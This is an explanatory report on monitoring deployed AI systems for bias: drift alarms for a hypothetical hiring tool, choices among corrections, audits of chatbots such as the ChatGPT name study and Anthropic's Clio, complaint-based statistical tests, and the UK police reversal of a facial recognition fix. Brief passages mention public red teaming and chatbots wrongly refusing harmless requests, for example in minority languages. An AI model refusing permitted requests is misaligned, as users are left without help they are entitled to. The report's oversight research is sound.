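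Researchers are also building tools that track a gap over time. *FairMon* (2026) lets users define a fairness requirement in a specification language and plots the results as decisions arrive. The post-processing study provides an open-source CUSUM, but it measures how far the gap exceeds a conventional limit of 10 points rather than the system's own baseline. With that setting, the employer's 9-point gap would take about eight months on average to trigger an alarm.

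An organisation that relies on a vendor's monitor depends on the vendor to keep offering it. AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can still use it.

### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that the gap has probably widened, but not why. The employer should first check for errors in its records, such as a missing batch of applications or a change in how it codes groups. It can then look in the log for changes to the model, the threshold or the advertised jobs around the time the gap began to grow.

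Because the provider updated the tool in week 13, the employer can run both versions on the same old applications. Suppose group B sent 400 applications in the four weeks before the update. The old version selected 108 of them and the new version selects 84. The new version rejects 32 people whom the old version selected and selects eight whom the old version rejected. The net fall of 24 is nearly four standard errors. The same fall between two separate sets of 400 applicants would be only about two standard errors, because differences between applicants would no longer cancel out.

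If both versions had selected 108 people, the update would not have caused the wider gap. The employer would then ask whether group B's new applicants differed from earlier ones, perhaps because it had advertised on another website. It could also check whether the tool's scores still predicted who was suitable, if it had outcomes for enough people.

*What Changed?* tries to distinguish automatically between a change in the people and a change in the rule linking their data to the outcome. In its simulated data, a monitor that tracked both separately detected every change, identified its type and gave no false alarms. Monitors that track only a model's errors tend to treat every change as a change in the rule. But real changes can be of both types at once, as all of them were in a test on insect sensor data.

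Automated diagnosis can also fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built a tool that tested whether a model relied on proxies for a patient's group. When they gave it the right proxies and only one cause was active, it was correct in all 144 cases. When they gave it unrelated columns instead, in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it reported no material disparity in 36 and gave data quality as the cause in the other 12. A reader of those reports would have had no way to tell that the tool had tested the wrong columns.

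### Choosing a correction

The best correction depends on the cause and on how quickly the organisation must act.

| Correction | Most useful when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New thresholds | Scores still rank people well within each group | Separate thresholds require group data for each decision and may be unlawful |
| Retraining | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed | It is slow and may leave the gap in place |
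| Changed human review | The harm falls on a manageable number of cases | Reviewers may be biased or overloaded |
| Rollback | An update caused the gap | The old version may have other faults |
| Shutdown | No quick correction is reliable | The replacement process may be no fairer |

Rollback is the obvious choice for the employer because the old version is available and, in the test on old applications, selected more people from group B than the new one did. If a change in the applicants had caused the gap instead, rolling back would achieve little, because the old version would treat the new applicants in much the same way.

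Lowering the threshold for group B could restore its selection rate to 27%. But if the employer can advance only 141 people a week, returning to a 3-point gap means selecting about 115 from group A and 26 from group B. That is about five fewer people a week from group A than after the update. The employer would also have to use each applicant's group in the decision, which raises legal questions that monitoring the totals does not.

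Retraining treats the cause more directly if old patterns no longer hold. But Vadlamani and colleagues note that organisations must correct deployed models quickly, which rules out full retraining. Retraining may also leave the gap in place, as routine updates did for some of the Veterans Affairs surgical models.

A recruiter could instead review the roughly 79 people from group B whom the tool rejects each week. Reviewing only those just below the threshold would save time but miss people whose scores the update had lowered a lot. The employer would need to measure the final decisions as well as the tool's recommendations.

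Shutting down a system stops it from doing further harm, but applicants still need decisions, and the people who take over may also be biased, like Amsterdam's caseworkers. The organisation should therefore keep measuring the gap in the process that replaces the system.

None of these corrections helps people the tool has already rejected. The employer can run the old version on the applications from weeks 13 to 16 and reconsider the rejected applicants whom that version would have selected. If the pattern matches the earlier test, this group would include about 32 people from group B.

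### When new thresholds help and when they harm

Changing thresholds is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the model. The post-processing study, published in September 2026, evaluated this method in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. It used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets thresholds for each group to satisfy a fairness constraint. When the constraint was equal selection rates, the results depended largely on the size of the original gap.

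- In 14 combinations of model and dataset, the gap was above 20 points before the correction. It narrowed in nine and widened in five.
- In four combinations, the gap was below 5 points. It widened in three.
- Three combinations, all from one healthcare dataset, lay in between. Two improved by more than 80%, and in the third the gap nearly tripled.

The failures to narrow large gaps came mostly from how the study measured the gaps. It compared the best-treated group with the worst-treated one, however small, and the COMPAS test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When groups of fewer than 30 people were left out, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed. In the remaining case, the thresholds had been chosen on the model's training data, and choosing them on separate data reversed the result. The table shows some of the changes in percentage points.

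| Dataset and model | Gap before | Gap after | Result of the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 | – |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 | Without tiny groups, 38.5 falls to 18.7 |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | With separate data for thresholds, 0.7 after correction |
| Farm lending, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 | – |

Constraints widened the gap in three of the four nearly fair cases, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. All four come from two lending datasets, which compare types of business or income bands instead of protected groups. One of the increases was only 0.1 points, and the largest was 2.2 points. A gap already close to zero also has little room to shrink, so almost any change to the thresholds is likely to widen it.

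The case for using thresholds when gaps are large is stronger, though five of the 14 combinations use the same law school data. Roy and colleagues' simulations also support this. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibrating the scores within each group made them more accurate as probabilities in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19.

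A correction can narrow the gap between groups and still harm people in all of them. One model of consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income group as for the highest. After the correction, the predicted rates were almost equal, but the model now predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income group would default, up from under 4% overall. In the data, 20% defaulted. Part of this increase came from the way the software chose thresholds, which also changed the balance between types of error. A lender that checked only the ratio would have counted the correction as a success while wrongly turning away many more borrowers from every group.

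The employer's 9-point gap lies in the middle range, where the study has only three results, all from one dataset. That is too little evidence to predict whether new thresholds would help. The employer would have to test any new thresholds on recent applications that it did not use to choose them, and check each group's selection and error rates as well as the gap.

### Measuring again

After the rollback, the employer resets *S* to zero and keeps monitoring. Suppose the measured gap returns to exactly 3 points. Four weeks of data would give an interval from about −1.9 to 7.9 points, which rules out the 9-point gap but not a breach of the 6-point limit. Ruling out a breach would take about 11 weeks of data.

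The employer should look at both selection rates during that time, because the gap would also return to 3 points if group A's rate fell to 24% while group B's stayed at 21%.

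## Overseeing general-purpose models: usage logs, user reports and outside tests

The hypothetical employer could measure a gap each week because its tool made one kind of decision about every applicant. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may draft a cover letter for one user, explain a medical test to another and write a bedtime story for a third. Its developer cannot summarize these uses with a single selection rate, and often cannot see who is affected.

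### Why the monitoring loop does not carry over

Selection rates and error rates describe yes-or-no decisions. A chatbot produces open-ended text, such as a bedtime story, that no later outcome can show to be correct or incorrect. It can also treat people unequally in ways these rates don't capture, such as by suggesting nursing to women and medicine to men who ask the same question.

An average over all uses can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 2% of requests for stories and to 0.02% of all other requests. If stories make up 3% of requests, the overall rate is about 0.08%, which looks negligible. A children's story app built on the same model would have a rate of 2%, about 25 times the overall rate.

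The model's developer may know little about that app. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers should disclose who uses their models and in which fields, because otherwise the provider and the deployer can each blame the other when a product discriminates. Disclosure would also reveal where many organisations depend on one model. If a hundred employers screen CVs with the same model, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them, and no single employer's records would show the pattern.

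Some harms are visible only to the deployer. Speech recognition systems make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a developer can measure this from recordings. If a court uses such a system for its transcripts, the mistakes may enter the official record and affect a case, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

Removing every bias before release is not a solution either, because what counts as bias depends on the use. A model that never produces racist language may be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. Raman and colleagues therefore think regulators should require companies to gather and disclose information about general-purpose models, instead of setting a numerical limit such as the four-fifths rule. They acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will act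 on it. A numerical limit can still make sense for a product with a defined task, such as a CV-screening service built on one of these models.

### Four methods for use after release

Raman and colleagues classify evaluation methods by when they are used, whether the data are artificial or come from real use, and whether insiders or outsiders do the work. Four of the methods apply after release.

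| Method | Data | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Artificial | Insiders |
| Public red teaming | Artificial | Outsiders |
| A/B testing | Real use | Insiders |
| Incident reporting | Real use | Outsiders |

In a simulation, a company generates conversations and studies the model's answers. In public red teaming, volunteers try to provoke harmful answers. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions of a system to different users and compares the results, but this reveals a fairness gap only if the company knows which groups the users belong to. Incident reporting relies on people noticing harm and telling someone.

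With artificial data, a tester can change one detail at a time, such as a user's name, and attribute any difference in the answers to that detail. However, people may never ask the questions the tester invents. Real conversations avoid this problem, but different groups ask about different things, so if women receive simpler answers than men, the reason may be that they asked simpler questions.

The classification helps identify gaps, but methods in the same category can find different things. Outside audits of public historical data and incident reports both draw on real use. An audit can show that a system rarely mentions some group, which incident reports would probably miss because few people complain about something that is absent.

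### The ChatGPT name study

Developers hold the records of real use, but having staff read them is a poor way to look for bias. In *Clio*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues point out that users tell chatbots sensitive things, some of the content is distressing, and people send millions of messages a day. Developers can have another language model read the records instead.

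OpenAI did this to find out whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, describe the study as the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chats. It had four main steps:

1. The researchers collected the opening messages of English-language chats by ChatGPT Plus subscribers from late 2023 to 9 January 2024, and removed personal information. They left out later messages because those depend on the chatbot's replies.
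2. A language model sorted about 11.4 million messages by task. Some 30% fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV. The researchers kept up to 20,000 messages per task and 100,000 random ones, about 1.1 million in total.
3. Six OpenAI models answered messages from this collection as if the user had a particular name. The researchers chose names typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people.
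4. The model GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to the same message. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom.

The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which answer belonged to which name. In early trials where they did, it marked nearly every difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

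A chatbot's answers also vary by chance. Suppose it suggests engineering projects half the time and teaching projects half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{stereotyped pair}) - P(\text{reverse pair})$$

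In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be for a chatbot that ignores the name.

In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% on requests to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

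They also tested versions of four models from before the final stage of training. Across 19 tasks, the finished models' stereotype rates were about a fifth of the earlier versions' rates. A customer who trains a finished model further for its own product might undo some of that improvement, so ChatGPT's low rate may not apply to that product.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers asked people to rate samples of answers to publicly available prompts.

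| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are fairly trustworthy on this evidence. The racial results were generally lower, but GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would have noticed, especially in the Hispanic comparison. Eloundou and colleagues report that other companies' models did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. In the Hispanic comparison, however, the largest Llama model they tried had a correlation of 0.69 with people's judgments, twice GPT-4o's.

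The study leaves out several ways a chatbot can discriminate. It covers only English, two genders and four racial groups. Because it changes only the user's name and not the message, it cannot show whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect or make grammatical mistakes. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of a user's chats, but it has access to the user's writing style in all of them.

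The study also concerns fairness to the user, but when a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, the applicants bear the risk. OpenAI's policies prohibited some high-stakes automated decisions, but a ban does not show how often people make them anyway.

The researchers tested models on real questions but did not examine the answers that users had received. It was a single study, although they write that OpenAI added internal evaluations to track these biases as a result. Outsiders cannot repeat it on the same messages because they are private.

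### Finding patterns across millions of conversations

The name study looked for a bias that the researchers had chosen in advance. Anthropic's Clio is meant to reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. It analyses conversations with the company's Claude models in several stages:

1. A model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
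2. The software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model gives each group a title and summary, again without private details.
4. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.
5. Analysts explore the remaining groups on a map, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information. The researchers estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company could afford to do it regularly.

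Anthropic has used Clio mainly to study what people do with Claude and to detect abuse. In one case, it used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam, then banned them. The published comparison closest to fairness is between languages, and it shows, for example, that conversations in Japanese and Chinese are more likely to discuss elderly care. It doesn't show whether Claude serves speakers of different languages equally well.

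Clio could also help with that question, because analysts can colour its map by the share of requests that Claude refused. They could look for topics on which Claude refuses more often in one language than in another, but would then need to check whether the requests were comparable.

However, the rule that protects privacy can also hide harm to small communities. Suppose Clio discards any group of fewer than 50 conversations. If a sample of 100,000 includes 40 conversations in which Claude wrongly refused a request in a minority language, they will disappear from the results. A sample of a million would contain about 400, enough to pass the limit, and would cost roughly $490 to analyse. Analysing more data therefore protects a small community better, even though it exposes more conversations to the software.

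The published results also exclude all business customers, including those who build products through Anthropic's programming interface (API). If an employer screened job applicants with Claude through the API, the results would not include that use.

### Bias in recent system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Reuel and colleagues scored such release documents and found that many from mid-2024 to mid-2025 contained little about bias. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 does cover bias. According to its summary, the model performs much like earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity". In June 2026, Anthropic reported the same for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and added that the model very rarely refused harmless requests in this and related areas.

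These statements are based on evaluation prompts, not customers' conversations. They are also relative, so "similar to earlier models" would be true whether all the models had a small bias or a large one. To interpret that phrase, a reader needs the actual difference between groups and its margin of error.

OpenAI has published a figure from live use, but it covers political bias. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the company tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each framed from five political perspectives. An automated grader checked the responses for faults such as one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, and OpenAI put the share of real-world responses with signs of political bias below 0.01%. Fox News described the work as part of an effort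 to reassure users.

The same method could be used to measure demographic bias, but a low rate of political bias does not show that demographic bias is also low. A chatbot can be even-handed about immigration policy and still give immigrants worse career advice. A very low rate of political bias across all responses is also hard to interpret when most responses have nothing to do with politics. If only 1% of conversations were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

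Developers can report what they learn from use before they release their next model. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised its alignment section six days later. Developers could add fairness measurements to a system card after release in the same way.

### Turning complaints into evidence

Individual reports can uncover harms that nobody anticipated, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that someone must combine them before an organisation can act on them.

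Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test that compares a group's share of complaints with its share of the system's users. If a group makes up 10% of users but files 20% of complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of two.

By Bayes' rule, this factor shows how much more likely members of the group are to complain than users in general:

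$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{complaint})}{P(G)} = \frac{P(\text{complaint} \mid G)}{P(\text{complaint})}$$

People may complain more because they suffer more harm or because they are readier to report it. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues set a limit, *b*, on how many complaints the group files per case of harm, compared with the average for all users. If the group is over-represented by at least a factor β, then:

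$$\text{relative risk of harm} \geq \frac{\beta}{b}$$

For example, suppose the group files at most 25% more complaints per case of harm than average and is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Its risk of harm is then at least 1.4 times the average (1.75/1.25).

Because complaints arrive one at a time, one version of the test works like the betting test for auditing decisions. The sceptic now bets on each new complaint, wagering that complaints come from the group more often than β allows. With 29 groups and a permitted false-alarm risk of 10%, the test raises an alarm when the sceptic's starting $1 for any one group has grown to $290.

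#### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to US reports from 2021 of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. Scientists now know that young men are at higher risk. The test identified men aged 18 to 29 before any other group, after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. With β = 2, the betting version needed 61 reports and would have flagged the group on 23 March 2021. The researchers think this might have been sooner than the analysis that established the pattern.

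The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for, and doctors and manufacturers had to report some cases. The database lacked information on race and ethnicity, so the test could not have revealed a racial disparity.

The second example used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage. The researchers wanted to find groups whose members were often refused despite having little debt relative to their income. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table shows how many complaints the betting test needed on average.

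| β | Mostly applicants with little debt complain | Everyone refused complains | Mostly applicants with heavy debt complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups that this test flagged first did have a higher risk, on average between 1.65 and 1.98 times that of all applicants. Requiring stronger over-representation made the test far slower, because fewer groups exceeded the limit and those that did exceeded it by less. A faster version was less reliable. In one setting, where mostly heavily indebted applicants complained, the groups it flagged first had a risk only 5% above average.

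#### When complaints mislead

The test can support a claim of unequal harm, but a negative result is not evidence of equal treatment. If members of a group suffer harm at twice the average rate but file half as many complaints per case, their share of complaints will match their share of users, and the test will miss the disparity. Such underreporting could easily happen among people who don't know that a system assessed them or who fear the consequences of complaining.

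The test also requires knowing the make-up of the user population. If a group makes up 20% of users but the database's operator believes the figure is 10%, the group will wrongly seem over-represented by a factor of two. A lender knows who applied for its loans, but a chatbot's developer may not know its users' race or disability, and an outside organisation that collects complaints knows even less. Raman and colleagues want deployers to disclose such data, but warn that collecting it could expose non-citizens and queer people to surveillance.

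Neither example involved a chatbot. Myocarditis is a defined event, whereas complaints about a chatbot might concern an insulting answer, a refusal or poor advice. Someone would have to sort these complaints into comparable types before running the test, leaving fewer in each type.

### What incident databases contain

Public incident databases catalogue notable failures of many AI systems, often from news coverage, instead of collecting everyone's experience of one system. One entry in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software.

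Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, examined the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. They counted an incident as related to diversity and inclusion if it affected people and explicitly involved an attribute such as race, age, disability or accent. If an incident seemed unfair but no attribute was clear, they marked it as needing more information.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
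|---|---|---|
| Incidents examined | 551 | 310 |
| Related to diversity and inclusion | 189 (34%) | 144 (46%) |
| Not related | 282 (51%) | 116 (37%) |
| More information needed | 80 (15%) | 50 (16%) |

Their summary that almost half the incidents were related is accurate only for AIAAIC, where they had analysed the first 310 of 575 entries. The share across both databases is 39%. Race was the most common attribute in each, with 78 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 62 in AIAAIC. Gender came second in the AI Incident Database, with 60 incidents, and age came second in AIAAIC, with 40.

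The classification involved a lot of judgement. When two researchers independently assessed the first 100 incidents, they disagreed on 26 and settled those by discussion. A court would not necessarily find racial discrimination in an incident classified as involving race.

The bigger problem is that the databases cannot be used to measure how common discrimination is. Shams and colleagues note that the databases miss unreported incidents and may over-represent some sectors, regions and communities. Cases that interest journalists are more likely to be included, so the prominence of race may partly reflect what newspapers cover. The entries also vary in scale. One covers 8,061 reports of malfunctions in robotic surgery over 13 years, including 144 deaths, while others concern a single wrongful arrest.

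The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to whether AI is becoming fairer, because it can rise when people use more AI or when reporters pay more attention. The databases are more useful as a source of problems to test for. After reading that ChatGPT wrote different recommendation letters for men and women, another developer can check its own model for the same fault.

### What outsiders can learn without the logs

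Outside researchers can run controlled tests without seeing anyone's conversations. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats the ability to send inputs and observe outputs as the minimum for an audit. That access is enough to repeat much of the name study, because Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that pass a user's profile to ChatGPT's models. Anyone with API access can vary the name and compare the answers.

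But the result may not match what ChatGPT's users experience. ChatGPT can also learn a name through its Memory feature, which outsiders cannot reproduce exactly. With GPT-4o mini, gender stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the name came from Memory as when it came from the profile. An outside audit that used the profile could therefore identify the tasks of concern but underestimate the rate of stereotypes by about half.

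Outsiders also lack a representative sample of user requests. Tamkin and colleagues found that two public collections of chats differ markedly from ordinary use of Claude. WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts, and in LMSYS more people test the model's limits. These differences can skew an audit because bias varies by task. In the earlier invented example, stories made up 3% of requests and the overall rate of stereotyped answers was 0.08%. An auditor whose collection contained 15% story requests would measure 0.32%, four times the true figure, even if the test contained no mistakes.

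Some researchers ask users to donate their own data instead. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than data from simulated users, and therefore harder for a company to dismiss. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people with the most sensitive conversations are probably the least willing to share them.

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, trusted third-party auditors typically get partial access, such as documentation and tests under controlled conditions, and regulators sometimes get more. Access to the model's internal parameters can help an auditor find out whether further training would weaken its safeguards, but the parameters contain no information about who uses the model. To learn whether the model refuses one group's requests more often in practice, an auditor needs the usage logs or figures calculated from them.

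### Whether auditors should have access to usage data

The main argument for access is that only the developer can currently check its own claims about live use. If OpenAI reports a stereotype rate below 0.1%, nobody else can tell whether the sample was representative or whether a different grader would have found more stereotypes. Raman and colleagues add that internal teams work within their organisation's priorities, while outsiders may raise problems that conflict with its profits. They also want legal protection for outside auditors.

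The strongest argument against giving auditors access to usage logs is the privacy of users who never agreed to let an auditor read their conversations. Removing names may not protect them, since the text itself can identify someone. Released collections of chats have contained personal details, sexual preferences and accounts of drug use. Developers also have commercial objections, because competitors could use the data to learn about a developer's customers. This is a reason to restrict who sees the data, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

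Much of the disagreement is about raw conversations, which auditors seldom need. An auditor could write the test, have the developer run it on the logs and receive only the totals. In the name study, similarly, a model read the private messages and people saw mainly statistics. Written summaries are not entirely safe, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might leak from those that Clio produces. Totals for large groups should carry less risk than written summaries.

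Under this arrangement, the developer would still control the logs, so the auditor would have to verify that the sample was random and know which customers it excluded. Business use is the hardest to cover because the relevant records may be spread across several companies, and Diakopoulos points out that auditing a whole system may require access to more than one of them. An outsider auditing a CV-screening service built on a general-purpose model might need the model's version history from its developer, its instructions from the company that built the service, and the applicants' results from the employer.

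## Why organisations stop looking

An organisation may fail to monitor a system for bias even when it has the data to do so, or it may find a disparity and leave it in place. Most of the evidence on why this happens comes from interviews in which practitioners describe their own work. The best-documented case comes from the British police, whose leaders corrected a biased facial recognition search and then reversed the correction.

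### How British police reversed a correction for bias

Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV, can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software, which the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) bought from Cognitec, returns photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. A trained operator checks these possible matches, and an investigating officer should then look for other evidence before acting on one. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test of the software.

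Signs of bias appeared early, in tests the year after the Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021. The upgraded algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups, as the journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute.

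In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the NPL had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 possible matches instead of 14,000. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

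In the tests, the system's false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the technology news site DIGIT. This rate is the share of searches that return a match even though the person is not in the database. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the differences by race, gender and age were statistically significant.

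The same rates suggest that the forces' complaint had some basis. If wrong matches were as rare in daily use as in the test, they could explain only a small part of the 42-point fall, and the higher threshold would have removed many correct matches too. But pictures from real investigations may be of lower quality than the test pictures. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to say what threshold the police now use. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights.

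The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also pointed out that trained officers review every result. Their review should reduce the number of people police wrongly investigate but may not reduce the disparity. If reviewers rejected 95% of the wrong matches in every group, about 28 of the 550 wrong matches for Black people would still reach an investigator, compared with fewer than one of the four for white people. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match.

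People who might have challenged the reversal learned of the bias late. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave several of the dates in a written answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The NPL shares its initial findings with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of it |
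| April 2025 | The NPL delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO, the data protection regulator, learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

The ICO's deputy commissioner said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office's summary did not mention that the threshold had been raised and then lowered again, which Wilding and Boffey revealed the following week.

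The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells such software, quotes figures from the inspection. Police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold changed. The two percentages may not cover the same systems, but nothing in them suggests that police had returned to the stricter setting.

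Other bodies pressed for changes in 2026. The ICO says in *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that all police forces should routinely test for bias and discriminatory outcomes. It audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights put further questions about racial bias to the Home Secretary.

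In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement algorithm to be operational in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says forces can begin to adopt it in 2027. By then, more than two years will have passed since police leaders learned that the old algorithm was biased. The government also plans a new watchdog and a requirement for independent bias tests.

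### Budgets and deadlines that end at launch

A development project usually has a budget and a delivery date, whereas monitoring has to continue for as long as anyone uses the system. If the team moves to another project at launch, nobody may have time to measure what happens next. Staying on briefly may not be enough either. The hypothetical employer with the screening tool needed about 11 weeks of data to estimate a fairness gap to within 3 percentage points, so a team that left after a month would not yet know whether the tool was treating both groups alike.

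There is good evidence that practitioners are short of time, but less evidence that the shortage begins at launch. The practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed were short of time from the start of a project. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied teams that keep working on their systems after release. They interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The participants build recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos a person sees.

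All 11 participants spent more than half their time building and validating models and 10% or less on fairness. Once a system was live, they were mainly concerned with keeping it running and did not treat unfair results as equally urgent. One participant described the technical staff as constantly on call.

But these teams kept looking for bias after launch, in what they described as a continuing cycle of testing and improvement. Some of their fairness work could only begin after release, because they could not predict how users would behave. One participant said it was not rare to find another bias in a deployed model. A permanent engineering team therefore makes later discoveries possible, though it does not guarantee that fairness gets much attention.

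Yan and colleagues carried out the interviews over three weeks in 2022, but the paper came out in 2025, so the interviews describe the companies before several years of rapid change. The researchers found participants through social media, direct emails and personal contacts, and spoke only to technical staff at very large companies. A small supplier that builds a tool for one customer may have no team left to look for bias after delivery.

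### Responsibility split between builders, operators and customers

The people who know how a system works often hand it to others who decide how to use it. Each side can then believe the other is responsible for fairness, as with the recruitment tools the ICO audited. This can also happen inside a company.

In the companies that Yan and colleagues studied, the fairness team typically joined a project only after launch, so it did not know the project's history or vocabulary. One participant complained that its feedback was based on outdated designs. The fairness specialists had time to look for problems but little power to get them fixed, because most participants could decide for themselves whether to act on the advice. One said that their own team would normally remove a single feature if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

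In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) draw on interviews with 21 specialists in machine-learning fairness from universities and industry. They identify three constraints on evaluating fairness in companies: a lack of power or access, the need to balance competing interests, and the need to win colleagues' support. They conclude that these constraints lead practitioners to settle for satisfactory evaluations instead of ideal ones.

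In the police case, Cognitec supplied the algorithm and the forces ran the searches. The Home Office commissioned the test "as the provider of the system", according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The Home Office does not issue guidance on thresholds, and a chief constable sets one for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, according to another answer in *Police*. Police chiefs learned of the findings about six months after the Home Office first saw them, though the minister says officials discussed the risks with policing experts.

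Divided responsibility may explain some of that delay, but not the reversal. The NPCC had the authority to correct the bias in every force with one decision. It made that decision, then reversed it because of what the forces stood to lose.

### Work that nobody's targets reward

Companies usually judge a technical team by overall results, which can hide a serious problem for a small group. A manager who sees only those results has little reason to pay for a correction, especially if it might make the service slightly worse for everyone else.

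Participants in the recommender study described this incentive. One wanted more time for fairness but accepted the current share, because "prioritizing efforts on improving 'important' metrics brings more impact" for the organisation. Most were neutral about spending more time on fairness. Participants were also wary of applying published methods for reducing bias to a live system, and one said that a large drop in performance would be "a disaster". After release, such a drop immediately affects real customers, so the same correction is riskier than during development.

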